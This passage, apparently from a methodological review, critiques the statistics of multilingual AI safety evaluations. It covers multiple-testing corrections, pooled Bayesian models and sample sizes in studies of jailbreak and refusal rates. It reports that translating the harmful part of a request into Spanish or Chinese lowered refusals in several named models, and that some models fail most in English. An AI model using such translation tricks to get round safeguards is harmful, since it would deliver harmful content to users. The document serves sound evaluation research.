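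The paper does have better evidence for small differences. The English and Chinese detection curves, averaged over the eight models, nearly overlapped in most modes. Each point combines 160 responses per language, so an average gap of 40 points would be visible. But those responses come from only 20 words, and the chart shows no intervals. Averaging can also hide gaps that run in opposite directions in different models.

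### Two word lists that are not translations

Even a significant gap between English and Chinese in this study would not show that language caused it. Hua and West merged four public lists of profanity and banned terms for English, used one dataset of offensive language for Chinese, and drew 20 words at random for each language. If the Chinese sample happened to have stronger insults, models would label more of its pictures negative even if they read both languages equally well. If the Chinese pictures were also harder to read, the two effects could cancel and leave no gap.

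One of the English sample entries printed in the paper is a mild swear word with a digit in place of its first letter. Gemini read the characters correctly but described them as plain text and labelled the picture neutral, which counted as a failure to detect. Several other entries are respellings of the same few words, so a sample of 20 may contain fewer than 20 independent entries. Hua and West acknowledge that the composition of the samples limits the comparison between languages, and that a model may recognise a word without finding it negative.

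Translated pairs would remove most of the difference in content and allow a McNemar test on each pair. Some insults have no close equivalent, so translators would have to drop or replace them.

### Fewer tests with more words

Hua and West could have tested the effect of language more precisely with the responses they already had. Averaging each model's results in each mode over the ten resolutions would reduce 640 tests to 64 and raise the number of responses per language from 20 to 200. The smallest detectable gap at the 5% level would fall from 44 points to 14 if those responses were independent, but they come from the same 20 words. With a correlation of 0.5 between responses to the same word, the design effect would be 5.5 and the smallest detectable gap about 33 points.

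Averaging can also hide a reversal. In the Chinese-words mode, the two Chinese-built models detected 69% of words at the lowest resolution, while the other six models detected 36%. At the three highest resolutions, the Chinese-built models detected none and the others detected 11% to 13%. An average over English and Chinese words would largely hide a similar reversal between the two languages.

One regression on all the responses can handle both problems. It would include terms for model, mode, resolution and language, account for the difficulty of each word, and estimate a single language gap with an interval. Interaction terms would test whether the gap changes with resolution or mode. *Interaction effect*, a guide to such models, points out that a significant interaction shows that the trends differ, so separate tests of every pair aren't needed to show this.

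Each word appears 640 times in the full data set, across eight models, eight modes and ten resolutions. If the correlation between responses to the same word were 0.1, the 12,800 responses in each language would be equivalent to about 197 independent ones, and the smallest detectable overall gap would be about 14 points. More pictures of the same 20 words would barely help, because with a correlation of ρ, 20 words can never be equivalent to more than 20/ρ independent responses, which is 200 here.

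Testing three resolutions instead of ten would help more, because the same number of responses would then cover 66 words per language and the smallest detectable gap in a single cell would fall from 44 points to about 24. To support a claim that language differences are negligible, the team would also need to decide beforehand how large a gap counts as negligible, then show that the interval around the estimated gap lies within that limit.

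## Translating one part of a request: gaps of five points that depend on the correction

Hua and West applied one cutoff to 763 tests of three kinds. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, chose just six main tests and wrote them down before collecting the main data. Even so, the statistical significance of three of their gaps, each about five percentage points, depends on which other tests the correction covers.

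### What a swap compares

The team split each harmful request into two parts. The asking part describes what the model should produce, such as a set of instructions, and the harmful part describes the activity the instructions are for. Each part could be in English, Chinese or Spanish, which gives nine conditions. The few words joining the parts stayed in English.

A test that translates whole requests can't show which part's translation makes a model less likely to refuse. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared conditions in pairs. The Spanish swap is the refusal rate with only the asking part in Spanish minus the rate with only the harmful part in Spanish. A positive swap means the model refuses less often when the harmful part is translated. Both rates come from the same requests, so the exact McNemar test applies.

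A swap also changes how much foreign text the prompt contains. In Chinese, the harmful part averages 14 characters and the asking part 6. The researchers acknowledge that a gap could come from the amount of translated text rather than the role of the translated part.

The study began with 300 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar collection, and kept 190. A request was kept only if at least two of three language models agreed on where its parts began and ended, and if all nine versions passed an automatic check for meaning and readability. The filtering keeps the comparison paired but changes the mix of requests. None of the 45 copyright requests remained, and only three of the 20 about chemical or biological harm did.

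The main analysis covered Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the chat model of the Chinese company DeepSeek, each answering every prompt once at temperature zero. They refused 95.8% and 97.4% of the all-English prompts. One language model served as the primary judge and another company's model as the second judge. According to the primary judge, the four swaps were:

| Swap | Refused only with asking part translated | Refused only with harmful part translated | Gap in points (95% interval) | Exact p-value |
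|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Spanish | 12 | 2 | +5.3 (1.6 to 9.1) | 0.013 |
| Gemini, Chinese | 13 | 3 | +5.3 (1.1 to 9.5) | 0.021 |
| DeepSeek, Spanish | 12 | 2 | +5.3 (1.6 to 8.9) | 0.013 |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2 | 3 | −0.5 (−2.6 to 1.6) | 1.00 |

### The same p-values under different corrections

The six planned tests cover these four swaps and, for each model, whether its Spanish and Chinese swaps differ. Zhou and colleagues corrected them with Holm's method and reported adjusted p-values. The method takes the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests left, including its own. If the result is smaller than the previous adjusted value, the method uses the previous value instead. An adjusted value below 0.05 is significant.

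The smallest of the six p-values, about 0.0004, is for the difference between DeepSeek's two swaps, and multiplying it by six gives only 0.002. The two Spanish swaps come next. The first becomes 0.0129 × 5, or 0.065, and the second becomes 0.052, which the method raises to 0.065. Gemini's Chinese swap becomes 0.064, which the method also raises to 0.065, so all three swaps narrowly miss significance.

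Other choices of family give different answers:

| Correction | Gemini, Spanish | Gemini, Chinese | DeepSeek, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.013 | 0.021 | 0.013 |
| Holm, three tests per model | 0.039 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| Holm, six planned tests | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Holm, twelve tests across four models | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Holm, all 46 refusal tests | 0.41 | 0.41 or more | 0.41 |
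| Benjamini-Hochberg, all 46 refusal tests | 0.037 | 0.0515 | 0.037 |

The row with three tests per model uses the rule that Zhou and colleagues applied to two models they added later. If they had also used it for Gemini and DeepSeek, all three swaps would have passed. The models' answers are the same across the rows.

The 46 tests include comparisons between other pairs of conditions and the average effect of translating each part. Benjamini-Hochberg over these 46 tests is more lenient than Holm over six because, as in the ASCII-art study, strong findings elsewhere in the family raise the cutoff. The adjusted values imply that the two Spanish swaps rank 15th and 16th, and the cutoff for 16th is 0.0174. Gemini's Chinese swap ranks 19th and misses its cutoff, with a p-value of 0.0213 against 0.0207.

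Some of the strong findings come from comparisons closely related to the swaps. Averaged over the languages of the asking part, translating the harmful part into Chinese lowered Gemini's refusal rate by 8.3 points, and translating it into Spanish lowered Gemini's rate by 6.7 points and DeepSeek's by 6.3. All three effects remain significant after a Holm correction over 46 tests. Translating the asking part lowered refusal by only one or two points, and none of those effects was significant.

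This does not show that the harmful part matters more, because a significant effect next to a non-significant one is not evidence that the two differ. The swap tests that difference directly, and its result fails the planned correction. The same caution applies to comparisons between models. The difference between the Spanish and Chinese swaps is 5.8 points for DeepSeek, which passes every correction, and zero for Gemini, but a direct test of whether the two models differ on this gives a p-value of 0.07.

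### Why the intervals exclude zero

The 95% intervals for all three positive swaps lie entirely above zero, but none of the swaps is significant after the planned correction. These results differ mainly because the intervals are pointwise. Each has its own 5% risk of missing the true gap and, like an uncorrected test, is not adjusted for the other five. The chance that at least one of the six misses could be as high as 30%.

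Correcting for six tests requires a 99.2% confidence level for each interval. Under the normal approximation, the interval for Gemini's Spanish swap runs from about 0.2 to 10.5 points, and the interval for its Chinese swap runs from about −0.2 to 10.9.

The Spanish interval still excludes zero, though barely, for a second reason. Zhou and colleagues calculated the intervals with a bootstrap over requests and the p-values with the exact McNemar test, which is more conservative. With 14 discordant pairs, a 12 to 2 split gives a p-value of 0.0129, and the next possible split, 13 to 1, gives 0.0018. Holm's second threshold, 0.01, falls between these values, so a single request decides whether the result is significant.

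The mid-p version of the test, which Fagerland and colleagues recommend, gives p-values of 0.007 for both Spanish swaps and 0.013 for Gemini's Chinese swap. All three would then be significant after Holm correction over the six planned tests.

### A second judge and other defensible choices

The second judge also labelled every response. Under its labels, the gap for the Spanish swap is 5.9 points for Gemini and 5.3 for DeepSeek, with adjusted p-values of 0.017 and 0.025, so both are significant after Holm correction over six tests. Gemini's Chinese swap falls to 4.8 points and is not significant. The published gaps and p-values imply that the Spanish splits changed from 12:2 to 12:1 for Gemini and to 11:1 for DeepSeek, so one or two different labels per model were enough to make the Spanish gaps significant.

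Zhou and colleagues also counted harmful answers, with a separate six-test correction for each judge. Here are the adjusted p-values for all four combinations:

| Outcome and judge | Gemini, Spanish | Gemini, Chinese | DeepSeek, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, primary judge | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Refusals, second judge | 0.017 | 0.105 | 0.025 |
| Harmful answers, primary judge | 0.037 | 0.196 | 0.047 |
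| Harmful answers, second judge | 0.005 | 0.067 | 0.025 |

Both Spanish swaps pass in every row except the team's main analysis. If the team had chosen its outcome or its judge after seeing this table, it could have announced a significant result. It had chosen refusals as its outcome before the main study, because its two judges agreed far better on refusals than on harmful answers in a pilot.

Handling missing data differently could also have changed the result. Gemini returned empty responses to ten prompts across the nine conditions, and the team treated these as missing. Counting them as non-refusals would have raised Gemini's Spanish swap by 1.0 point and its Chinese swap by 1.5, giving splits of 14:2 and 16:3. All three positive swaps would then have passed the planned correction.

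The four rows share the same responses, so they are not four independent confirmations, but they show that the Spanish result doesn't depend on one judge's errors. The effects of the Spanish swaps are probably real, though their size is uncertain. The evidence for an effect from Gemini's Chinese swap is weaker.

A sample of 190 requests is too small for gaps of this size. If the true gap were 5.3 points, the test would have had at best about an even chance of passing Holm's second threshold. Reaching 80% power would have taken about 300 requests, the number the team had before filtering. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) excludes any McNemar comparison with fewer than 20 discordant pairs as underpowered. That rule would exclude all four swaps in Gemini and DeepSeek, since none has more than 16 discordant pairs.

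### Mistral's 13.7 points

After seeing the results for Gemini and DeepSeek, Zhou and colleagues ran the same prompts through two more models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Mistral's Small 4. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97% of requests in every condition, which left little room for a gap, and its swaps produced gaps of 0.5 and 1.6 points.

The gap for Mistral's Spanish swap was 13.7 points, with an interval of 8.4 to 18.9. The model refused 28 requests only when the asking part was translated, and two only when the harmful part was translated. The exact p-value is about 0.0000009. The result stays significant after correction over Mistral's three tests, over all 23 of its refusal tests, or over twelve tests across the four models, where the adjusted p-value is 0.00001. With the second judge's labels, the gap is 12.1 points. For Mistral's Chinese swap, the gap was 2.6 points and the corresponding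 split was 18 to 13.

The result is exploratory because the team chose to test Mistral after looking at earlier results. No correction can fully account for that choice, since nobody knows how many other models or languages the team might have tried if Mistral had shown no gap. But the p-value stays significant even with a Bonferroni correction for 57,000 tests, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the whole gap.

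Mistral's gap may still be inflated by the winner's curse, since it is the largest of the eight gaps. All eight come from the same 190 requests and one translation system, so adding models can't show whether new requests would give a similar gap. Mistral also had the lowest refusal rate on all-English prompts, 88.4%, but four models are too few to tell whether models that refuse less often generally have larger gaps.

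### Which tests belong together

The choice of family, the set of tests corrected together, can decide whether a headline result is significant. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, examined a benchmark for sycophancy, a model's tendency to give up a correct answer when a user objects. Moving the instruction about answer format from the objection to the original question made one small model give in more often and another less often. The p-value for the difference between the models was 0.0059.

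The paper applies Holm's method to three families of tests. In a family of six main hypotheses, the p-value of 0.0059 is the fourth smallest and falls below its threshold of 0.0167. Among the 13 tests of the instruction's position, it is the second smallest but exceeds its threshold of 0.0042. Among all 41 tests in the paper, it also exceeds its threshold of 0.0021.

Gupta and colleagues adopt the family of six. They argue that the family of 41 counts a repeat run as a new test and gives a control check the same weight as a main claim. That is a fair complaint, because a team shouldn't be penalized for replicating its own result. But the argument favours the family in which their result survives correction, and they would not have needed it if they had published the list of six before running the tests. They did report all three versions, which at least lets readers disagree.

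*When to Adjust for Multiple Testing* (Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule for medical researchers that works well here. Researchers should correct if and only if they give some results more emphasis because their p-values are small. The family is the set of tests from which they picked those results. They need no correction if they report every test with equal emphasis and draw no special conclusion from the significant ones.

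Their example is a company that tests three doses of a drug and finds a significant effect only at the third. If the company then proposes to market the third dose, it has selected that result because it was significant, so it must correct over all three, even if it argues that it tested three separate hypotheses.

The rule supports the twelve-test family for Mistral, because Zhou and colleagues' abstract highlights Mistral's Spanish swap from among eight swaps and four differences between swaps. For the planned tests, they report all four swaps and say that none survived correction, which treats the results evenly.

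Hoffmann and colleagues' rule can also reduce the number of tests in a family. In one of their examples, an animal experiment has 96 possible tests, but only eight could change what the researchers would emphasise. The others include tests of a drug already known to work and of doses that serve as plausibility checks. A jailbreak study could leave out tests of a plain-English control or a rerun of an earlier condition for the same reason.

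They admit that "emphasis" is open to interpretation and that researchers can convince themselves afterwards that they always meant to focus on a particular result. Their remedy is pre-registration, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, calls the practice "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. Zhou and colleagues recorded their six tests in their own configuration files, which is weaker than pre-registration because no outside body holds a dated copy.

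A registered plan is useful even when the researchers depart from it. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) registered a Holm correction over a family of five tests, but the original analysis code omitted the correction, and an earlier version of the paper applied it to sixteen tests. Because the family was specified in the registration, the researchers could return to the registered five, and no conclusion changed.

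### The case against correcting

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman made the best-known case against correction in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). He objected that correction reduces false alarms but increases missed effects. He also thought that assuming chance is the default explanation for what researchers observe undermines the basis of empirical science. He argued that scientists should follow leads that may turn out to be wrong, or they will miss important findings.

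This argument applies to safety testing. When evaluators search for languages in which a model gives harmful answers, a false alarm leads to another round of testing, while a missed weakness may stay in a product that millions of people use. A threshold of 0.05/46 therefore makes little sense for a first search.

Studies that skip the correction don't always give this reason. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* makes 21 comparisons without it, and its only stated reason is that the work is exploratory. A two-proportion test on its published rates reproduces its 14 significant pairs. Holm over all 21 tests keeps nine of these, and Benjamini-Hochberg keeps 13. One of the five pairs Holm drops is Qwen2.5 7B, at 29.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B, at 18.4%.

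One of Rothman's critics, Frane (2019), replies in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem* that Bonferroni and similar methods limit false alarms even when only some of the effects are absent, so using them doesn't assume that every effect is due to chance. In GPT-4's twelve languages, for example, Holm's method protects against a false claim about Italian even though the gap for Zulu is certainly real.

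Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, consider Bonferroni justified only where real effects are unlikely and false alarms are so much worse than missed effects that a power of a few percent is acceptable. But they also think that omitting formal correction is very misleading in a broad search through many weak possibilities, because people can't judge by intuition how many of the hits are due to chance. An evaluator with hundreds of combinations of model, language and framing is in a similar situation. Greenland and Hofman prefer models that estimate all the effects together.

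They are more tolerant of uncorrected tests when a study has one focused question, a few closely related tests, and equal emphasis on every result. This is close to Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, and Zhou and colleagues' four planned swaps roughly meet these conditions.

Skipping the correction is easier to defend than applying it when an evaluator is deciding what to test next, but not when deciding what to claim. Neither option helps much with tests chosen after seeing the data, because a correction over the published tests leaves out the ones the evaluator tried and dropped.

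### Screening first, then confirming

Evaluators can avoid much of the conflict by searching and confirming in separate steps, as Wei and colleagues did with their second set of prompts. In the first step, evaluators screen with a lenient threshold and make no claims. In the second, they write down a short list of comparisons, test them on new data, and correct strictly over that list alone.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a study of how small models repair their own code, uses a strict version of this procedure. In one experiment the planned hypotheses gave mixed results, while two unplanned comparisons had p-values of 0.0025 and 0.0020. Both would have survived a Bonferroni correction over all ten possible comparisons. The researchers still treated them only as leads. Each could be tested once in a new, pre-registered experiment, and the original data could not count towards the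 result.

Other studies separate the two kinds of test within one data set. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) applies one Benjamini-Hochberg correction to 42 exploratory tests and keeps its registered main hypotheses out of that family. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of systems in which models hand work to one another, uses several small Holm families fixed before the runs. It does not correct across those families, so the chance of at least one false alarm in the paper is still higher than 5%.

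Getting new data is the hard part. Gringras registered a second phase that was supposed to use new questions, but its 600 questions turned out to be in the main data set too. The paper now presents that phase as purely descriptive and omits the registered tests.

For Zhou and colleagues' study, the screening step could test all eight swaps at the uncorrected 5% level. Four would go forward: the Spanish and Chinese swaps in Gemini, and the Spanish swaps in DeepSeek and Mistral. If no swap had a real effect, eight tests would produce at most 0.4 false alarms on average, so little follow-up testing would be wasted.

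The confirmation would then need new requests. With Holm over four tests, the strictest threshold is 0.0125. If the share of discordant pairs stayed the same, detecting a true swap of 5.3 points with 80% power would take about 285 requests, and detecting one of 13.7 points would take about 85. The original collection has only 61 unused requests that contain both parts, so the team would have to find or write most of the new ones. These estimates are also somewhat optimistic because of the winner's curse.

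Requiring two passes also misses more real gaps. A gap with an 80% chance of passing each step has a 64% chance of passing both. An evaluator who worries most about missed weaknesses can act on the screening result immediately, for instance by telling the developer which language looks weak, and wait for the second step before publishing the claim.

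## Ten languages and 61 model configurations: one model in place of many tests

A correction such as Holm's starts from separate estimates and requires stronger evidence for each. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates every effect together in one statistical model, the approach that Greenland and Hofman prefer. The paper covers 61 configurations of 16 language models. Each configuration answered 315 harmful requests ten times in each of ten languages, giving 1.9 million responses in total. Comparing English with each of the other nine languages for every configuration would take 549 tests, and comparing every translated request with its English original would take another 2,835.

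### MultiJail and its first result

The requests come from MultiJail, a data set that Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, built from 15 prompts in OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 300 from an Anthropic collection. Native speakers translated them into nine languages, three for each level of available text: Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese (high), Arabic, Korean and Thai (medium), and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese (low). The team put every version once, at temperature zero, to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and GPT-4. These were the shares of unsafe responses:

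| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Bengali alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.63% | 4.34% | 11.32% | 14.92% | 28.25% |
| GPT-4 | 0.95% | 3.60% | 4.13% | 10.16% | 12.70% |

In 2023, Deng and colleagues concluded that speakers of low-resource languages were about three times as likely to get harmful content as speakers of high-resource ones. This result shaped what later researchers expected to find.

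Each group average covers only three languages, and Bengali has a large influence on the low-resource average. Without Bengali, that average falls to 8.3% for ChatGPT, below its medium-resource average, and to 8.9% for GPT-4, still about twice its medium-resource average. The steady rise from high- to low-resource languages therefore depends on Bengali for ChatGPT but not for GPT-4.

### One equation for every response

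Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method that exam designers developed to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the configuration is the student, the request is the question, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. The probability of a safe response is

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88% and −2 becomes 12%. The other symbols are:

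- θ, the configuration's general robustness
- δ, how much safer or less safe that configuration is in this language
- β, how hard the request is to handle safely in English
- γ, how much harder this language is for all requests and configurations
- τ, the extra difficulty of this one request in this one language
- α, how sharply the request separates robust configurations from weak ones

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are zero there.

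Suppose α is 1, a configuration has a robustness of 3, and a request has a hardness of 1. In English the bracket equals 2 and the model responds safely 88% of the time. If Bengali adds a general difficulty of 0.5, the rate falls to 82%. If this request also has a specific gap of 1.5 in Bengali, the rate falls to 50%. An overall failure rate would mix these causes.

The equation alone can't separate γ from τ. If every request were 0.5 harder in Bengali, a language difficulty of 0.5 with no specific gaps would fit the data just as well as a language difficulty of zero with a gap of 0.5 on every request. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 "anchor" requests, whose results differed least between English and the other languages, and held the gaps for those requests close to zero.

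They checked this choice on simulated data with known gaps. When the gaps ran equally in both directions, at most 4% of the chosen anchors had a real gap. When half the requests had a gap and all the gaps ran the same way, 60% of the anchors had one, which is worse than picking at random. With a mix that resembled the real data, between 3% and 27% of the anchors had a real gap. The estimates of language difficulty are therefore least reliable in the case that worries safety researchers most, when translation makes many requests harder at once.

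### How pooling shrinks a noisy gap

With 2,835 specific gaps to estimate, some will look large by luck. The statistical model deals with this through partial pooling, which pulls noisy estimates towards the overall pattern and leaves precise ones nearly alone. In the simplest version, the true gaps follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation *s*. If the observed gap is *y* with standard error SE, the pooled estimate is

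μ + *w* × (*y* − μ), where *w* = *s*²/(*s*² + SE²).

The weight *w* is the share of the observed difference that survives. Here is an invented example in percentage points, with an average gap of 4 and a standard deviation of 3:

| Language | Observed gap with English | Standard error | Weight | Pooled gap | Remaining uncertainty (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 12 | 4 | 0.36 | 6.9 | 2.4 |
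| Swahili | −2 | 4 | 0.36 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Bengali | 12 | 1 | 0.90 | 11.2 | 0.9 |

Thai and Bengali have the same observed gap, but the Thai estimate comes from a small sample, so pooling shrinks it by almost half. Before pooling, Thai and Swahili differ by 14 points, or about 2.5 standard errors, which would be significant in an uncorrected test. After pooling, they differ by 5 points, or about 1.5 standard errors, which would not be significant.

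Zhang and colleagues expected most specific gaps to be near zero and a few to be very large. A single bell curve suits gaps of roughly similar size, so they used a sparse prior called the horseshoe instead. In a Bayesian analysis, a prior is the assumption made about a quantity before the data are used. The horseshoe gives each gap its own bell curve around zero. Most of these curves are narrow, but a few can be extremely wide if the data support it.

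In a simple version where the prior's overall scale equals the standard error, an observed gap of one standard error shrinks to about 0.4 standard errors, while a gap of five shrinks only to about 4.6. A normal prior that shrank the small gap by the same proportion would shrink the large one to 1.9.

Under this statistical model, the request with the largest gap in the real data is about hot-wiring a car, with a gap of 8.6 in Swahili and 8.2 in Bengali. The Bengali translation instead asks how to warm the car up. Native speakers who checked the Chinese, Thai and Bengali requests found six serious mistranslations among the 50 largest gaps, compared with about two expected by chance. These gaps are much too large to be sampling error, but at least some of them come from faults in the data set rather than in the language models. Across all requests, translation quality explains only about 1%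 of the variation in the gaps.

The car request also accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps, each in a different language. All gaps are relative to English, so a request that models refuse unusually often in English will show a gap in nearly every other language. When Zhang and colleagues refitted the model with other reference languages, any two versions shared about 55 of their top 100 gaps, judging by the published overlap, compared with the three or four expected by chance. The list is therefore far from random, but almost half of it depends on the choice of reference language.

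### When pooling can replace a correction

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that models of this kind make most corrections unnecessary. A Bonferroni correction leaves every estimate where it was and widens the interval around it. Pooling moves the estimates towards each other instead. For two groups with the same standard error, it multiplies the number of standard errors between them by

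1/√(1 + SE²/*s*²).

For Thai and Swahili in the example, this factor is 0.6. If the groups hardly differ, *s* is small, the factor is close to zero, and almost no comparison looks significant. If they differ a lot, the factor is close to 1 and pooling has almost no effect. The data determine how strong the adjustment is, whereas Bonferroni applies the same correction either way.

Gelman and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on a real study of exam coaching in eight schools. They drew true effects for the schools, added realistic noise, compared all 28 pairs, and repeated this 1,000 times:

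| | Separate estimates | Pooled estimates |
|---|---|---|
| True effects vary little (standard deviation 5): significant pairs | 7% | 0.5% |
| Of these, right about which school is better | 63% | 89% |
| True effects vary more (standard deviation 10): significant pairs | 12% | 3% |
| Of these, right about which school is better | 86% | 96% |

In the first setting, without correction, the separate estimates produced at least one significant pair in 47% of the simulated studies, and the pooled estimates did so in 5%.

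In that setting, the pooled analysis correctly identified only about a tenth as many real differences as the uncorrected one. A team screening for weak languages might prefer the uncorrected analysis's longer but less reliable list, for the reasons Rothman gave.

The argument depends on the kind of effects being studied. Gelman and colleagues rarely believe that a true effect is exactly zero, and worry more about getting its direction or size wrong. They accept that effects of exactly zero make sense in genetics, and that a classical correction "may not be such a bad idea" where effects are known to be tiny. Their view fits safety testing reasonably well, because two languages are very unlikely to have exactly equal failure rates.

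The groups must also be exchangeable, meaning that nobody has a reason in advance to expect one to be higher than another. If there is such a reason, the model should include it. Gelman and colleagues, for example, would not treat the 120 combinations of five outcomes, three treatments, two sexes and four racial groups as exchangeable.

Zhang and colleagues' gaps don't fully meet this condition. In their analysis of the 275 non-anchor requests, the strongest pattern was a gap common to all nine languages, and the next loosely separated high-resource from low-resource languages. A prior that treats the car request in Thai and the car request in Bengali as unrelated draws ignores both patterns. Adding a term for each request's average gap outside English and another for resource level would let the model use them.

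### More responses or more requests

Zhang and colleagues chose ten responses per request after a simulation. They generated artificial safe and unsafe labels driven by a single underlying trait, general safety, and measured how much of the variation the strongest pattern in the data explained. It explained 24% with one response per request, 73% with ten, and more than 85% with thirty. The paper's first version, released in May 2026, presented these figures as measurements on the real responses, but the revised version describes them as simulated.

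Simple arithmetic nearly reproduces these figures. If 24 parts of the variation are signal and 76 are noise from the randomness of single answers, averaging ten answers cuts the noise to 7.6 parts and raises the signal's share to 24/31.6, or 76%. Averaging thirty answers raises it to about 90%.

As Miller's formula implies, repeats make the results for *these* requests more precise but say little about other requests. Take a model that fails 10% of the time in one language, and suppose the correlation between its responses to the same request is 0.6. (The median agreement between different settings of one model in the study was 0.59.) The standard errors are then:

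| Design | Responses | Failure rate for the language | Failure rate for one request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 315 requests, one response each | 315 | 1.7 points | 30 points |
| 315 requests, ten responses each | 3,150 | 1.4 points | 9.5 points |
| 3,150 requests, one response each | 3,150 | 0.5 points | 30 points |

In the third column, collecting ten times as many responses to the same requests barely reduces the standard error, and no number of repeats would bring it below 1.3 points. The last column is for a request that fails 10% of the time, where only repeats help. Zhang and colleagues wanted to find specific requests that go wrong in specific languages, so repeats were the right choice for them. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model is less safe in Swahili should spend on more requests instead, even though each new request costs more than a repeat.

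A single response per request is least reliable in the study's low-resource languages, which had more requests that a model sometimes answered safely and sometimes didn't. Collecting several responses per request therefore matters most in those languages.

### Are 22 of 61 configurations really 22 findings?

The paper's most surprising result is that English had the highest failure rate of all ten languages in 22 of the 61 configurations, reversing the pattern of 2023. These were all 16 of Grok's configurations, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five.

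The 61 configurations are 16 language models from five companies, each run at up to four temperature settings. Two settings of the same model differed in estimated robustness by 0.044 on average, while different models with similar overall failure rates differed by 0.465. The intraclass correlation between settings was 0.997, so four settings of a model provide about as much information as one.

If all ten languages were equally safe, English would come out worst about one time in ten. The strength of the evidence against this depends on what counts as an independent unit:

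| Unit | Number | English worst | Expected by chance | Probability of a count this high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | 61 | 22 | 6.1 | about 1 in 20 million |
| Language model | 16 | 6 | 1.6 | 0.3% |
| Company | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 8% |

The middle row comes from a check by Zhang and colleagues, who refitted the statistical model with one setting per language model. They present the similar proportions, 37.5% and 36.1%, as evidence of robustness. The similarity shows that the extra settings did not distort the share, but settings of the same language model are near-copies and were bound to agree. The last row counts only companies for which every configuration failed most in English. Five companies are too few to say how common the reversal is across the industry.

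The reversal is probably real for Grok. Across all 16 configurations, its failure rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali, the lowest of the ten languages. Each figure covers 50,400 responses but only 315 requests. Even if all 160 responses to a request were identical, the gap would be more than three standard errors. Most of the gap comes from the eight configurations without a reasoning step, which failed 35.4% of the time in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The eight with a reasoning step failed 10.0% of the time in English and 6.8% in Bengali, a gap of only about 1.5 standard errors under the same assumption.

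DeepSeek's part in the reversal is weaker evidence. Its four configurations failed on 2.9% to 3.0% of requests, or nine or ten requests per language on average. One or two extra failures could make English the worst of the ten languages, and because the four configurations received the same requests and behaved almost identically, the same chance result would appear in all four.

English was the least safe language when the team pooled all 61 configurations, but the pooled ranking of languages largely follows Grok's, because Grok accounts for 16 of the configurations and has the highest failure rates.

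### The replication and the incomprehension check

Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on XSafety, another multilingual set of harmful requests. They used 3,080 prompts in ten languages, six of them new, with one response per prompt. They dropped eight Gemini configurations because of API errors, leaving 53. English was again the worst language in 22 of them.

The totals match, but the group's members changed. Eight Grok configurations dropped out and eight GPT configurations joined, even though GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese on MultiJail. The replication supports the claim that English is not reliably the safest language. It also shows that a model's worst language depends on the requests and the languages tested, so developers shouldn't treat either list as a stable property of their models.

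A safe-looking response can also come from a model that didn't understand the question, as happened with GPT-4 in Hmong. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in Grok, the only family with signs of the problem. They had a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, label each response in four languages as genuine or as a failure to understand. It labelled 2.2% of the responses in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali as failures to understand, with the highest rate in Javanese (4%). Removing all responses with that label raised the safety failure rate from 15.4% to 16.1% in Javanese and from 22.0% to 22.3% in English. English remained 6 to 10 points above the other three.

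The team also read 300 pairs of requests and responses from the configurations that did worst in English. They found detailed compliance in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages, so incomprehension doesn't explain Grok's reversal. The audit can't rule out partial comprehension, though, because a refusal triggered by an alarming word in a half-understood request would still look genuine.

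Near-copies also affect the tests of the item response model. Zhang and colleagues hid a random fifth of the results and measured how well the model predicted them using the AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen safe response a higher score than a randomly chosen unsafe one. The AUC was 0.939, against 0.887 without the request-specific gaps and 0.894 for a plain table of each request's safety rate in each language. But when they hid a result for one temperature setting, near-copies from the same language model at other settings usually stayed in the data. When they hid all of a company's models, the plain table did better than the item response model, 0.863 to 0.834. When they hid a whole language, the item response model did best, at 0.875, because a table of rates by language has no rates for a language left out of the data.

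### A Bayesian model that doesn't pool its gaps

Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, also used a Bayesian model, but their study's design gives much less protection against chance findings. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni on 363 harmful scenarios, each as plain text and with an image, in US English and Mexican Spanish. Nine native speakers of each language rated every response in that language, giving 52,272 ratings in total.

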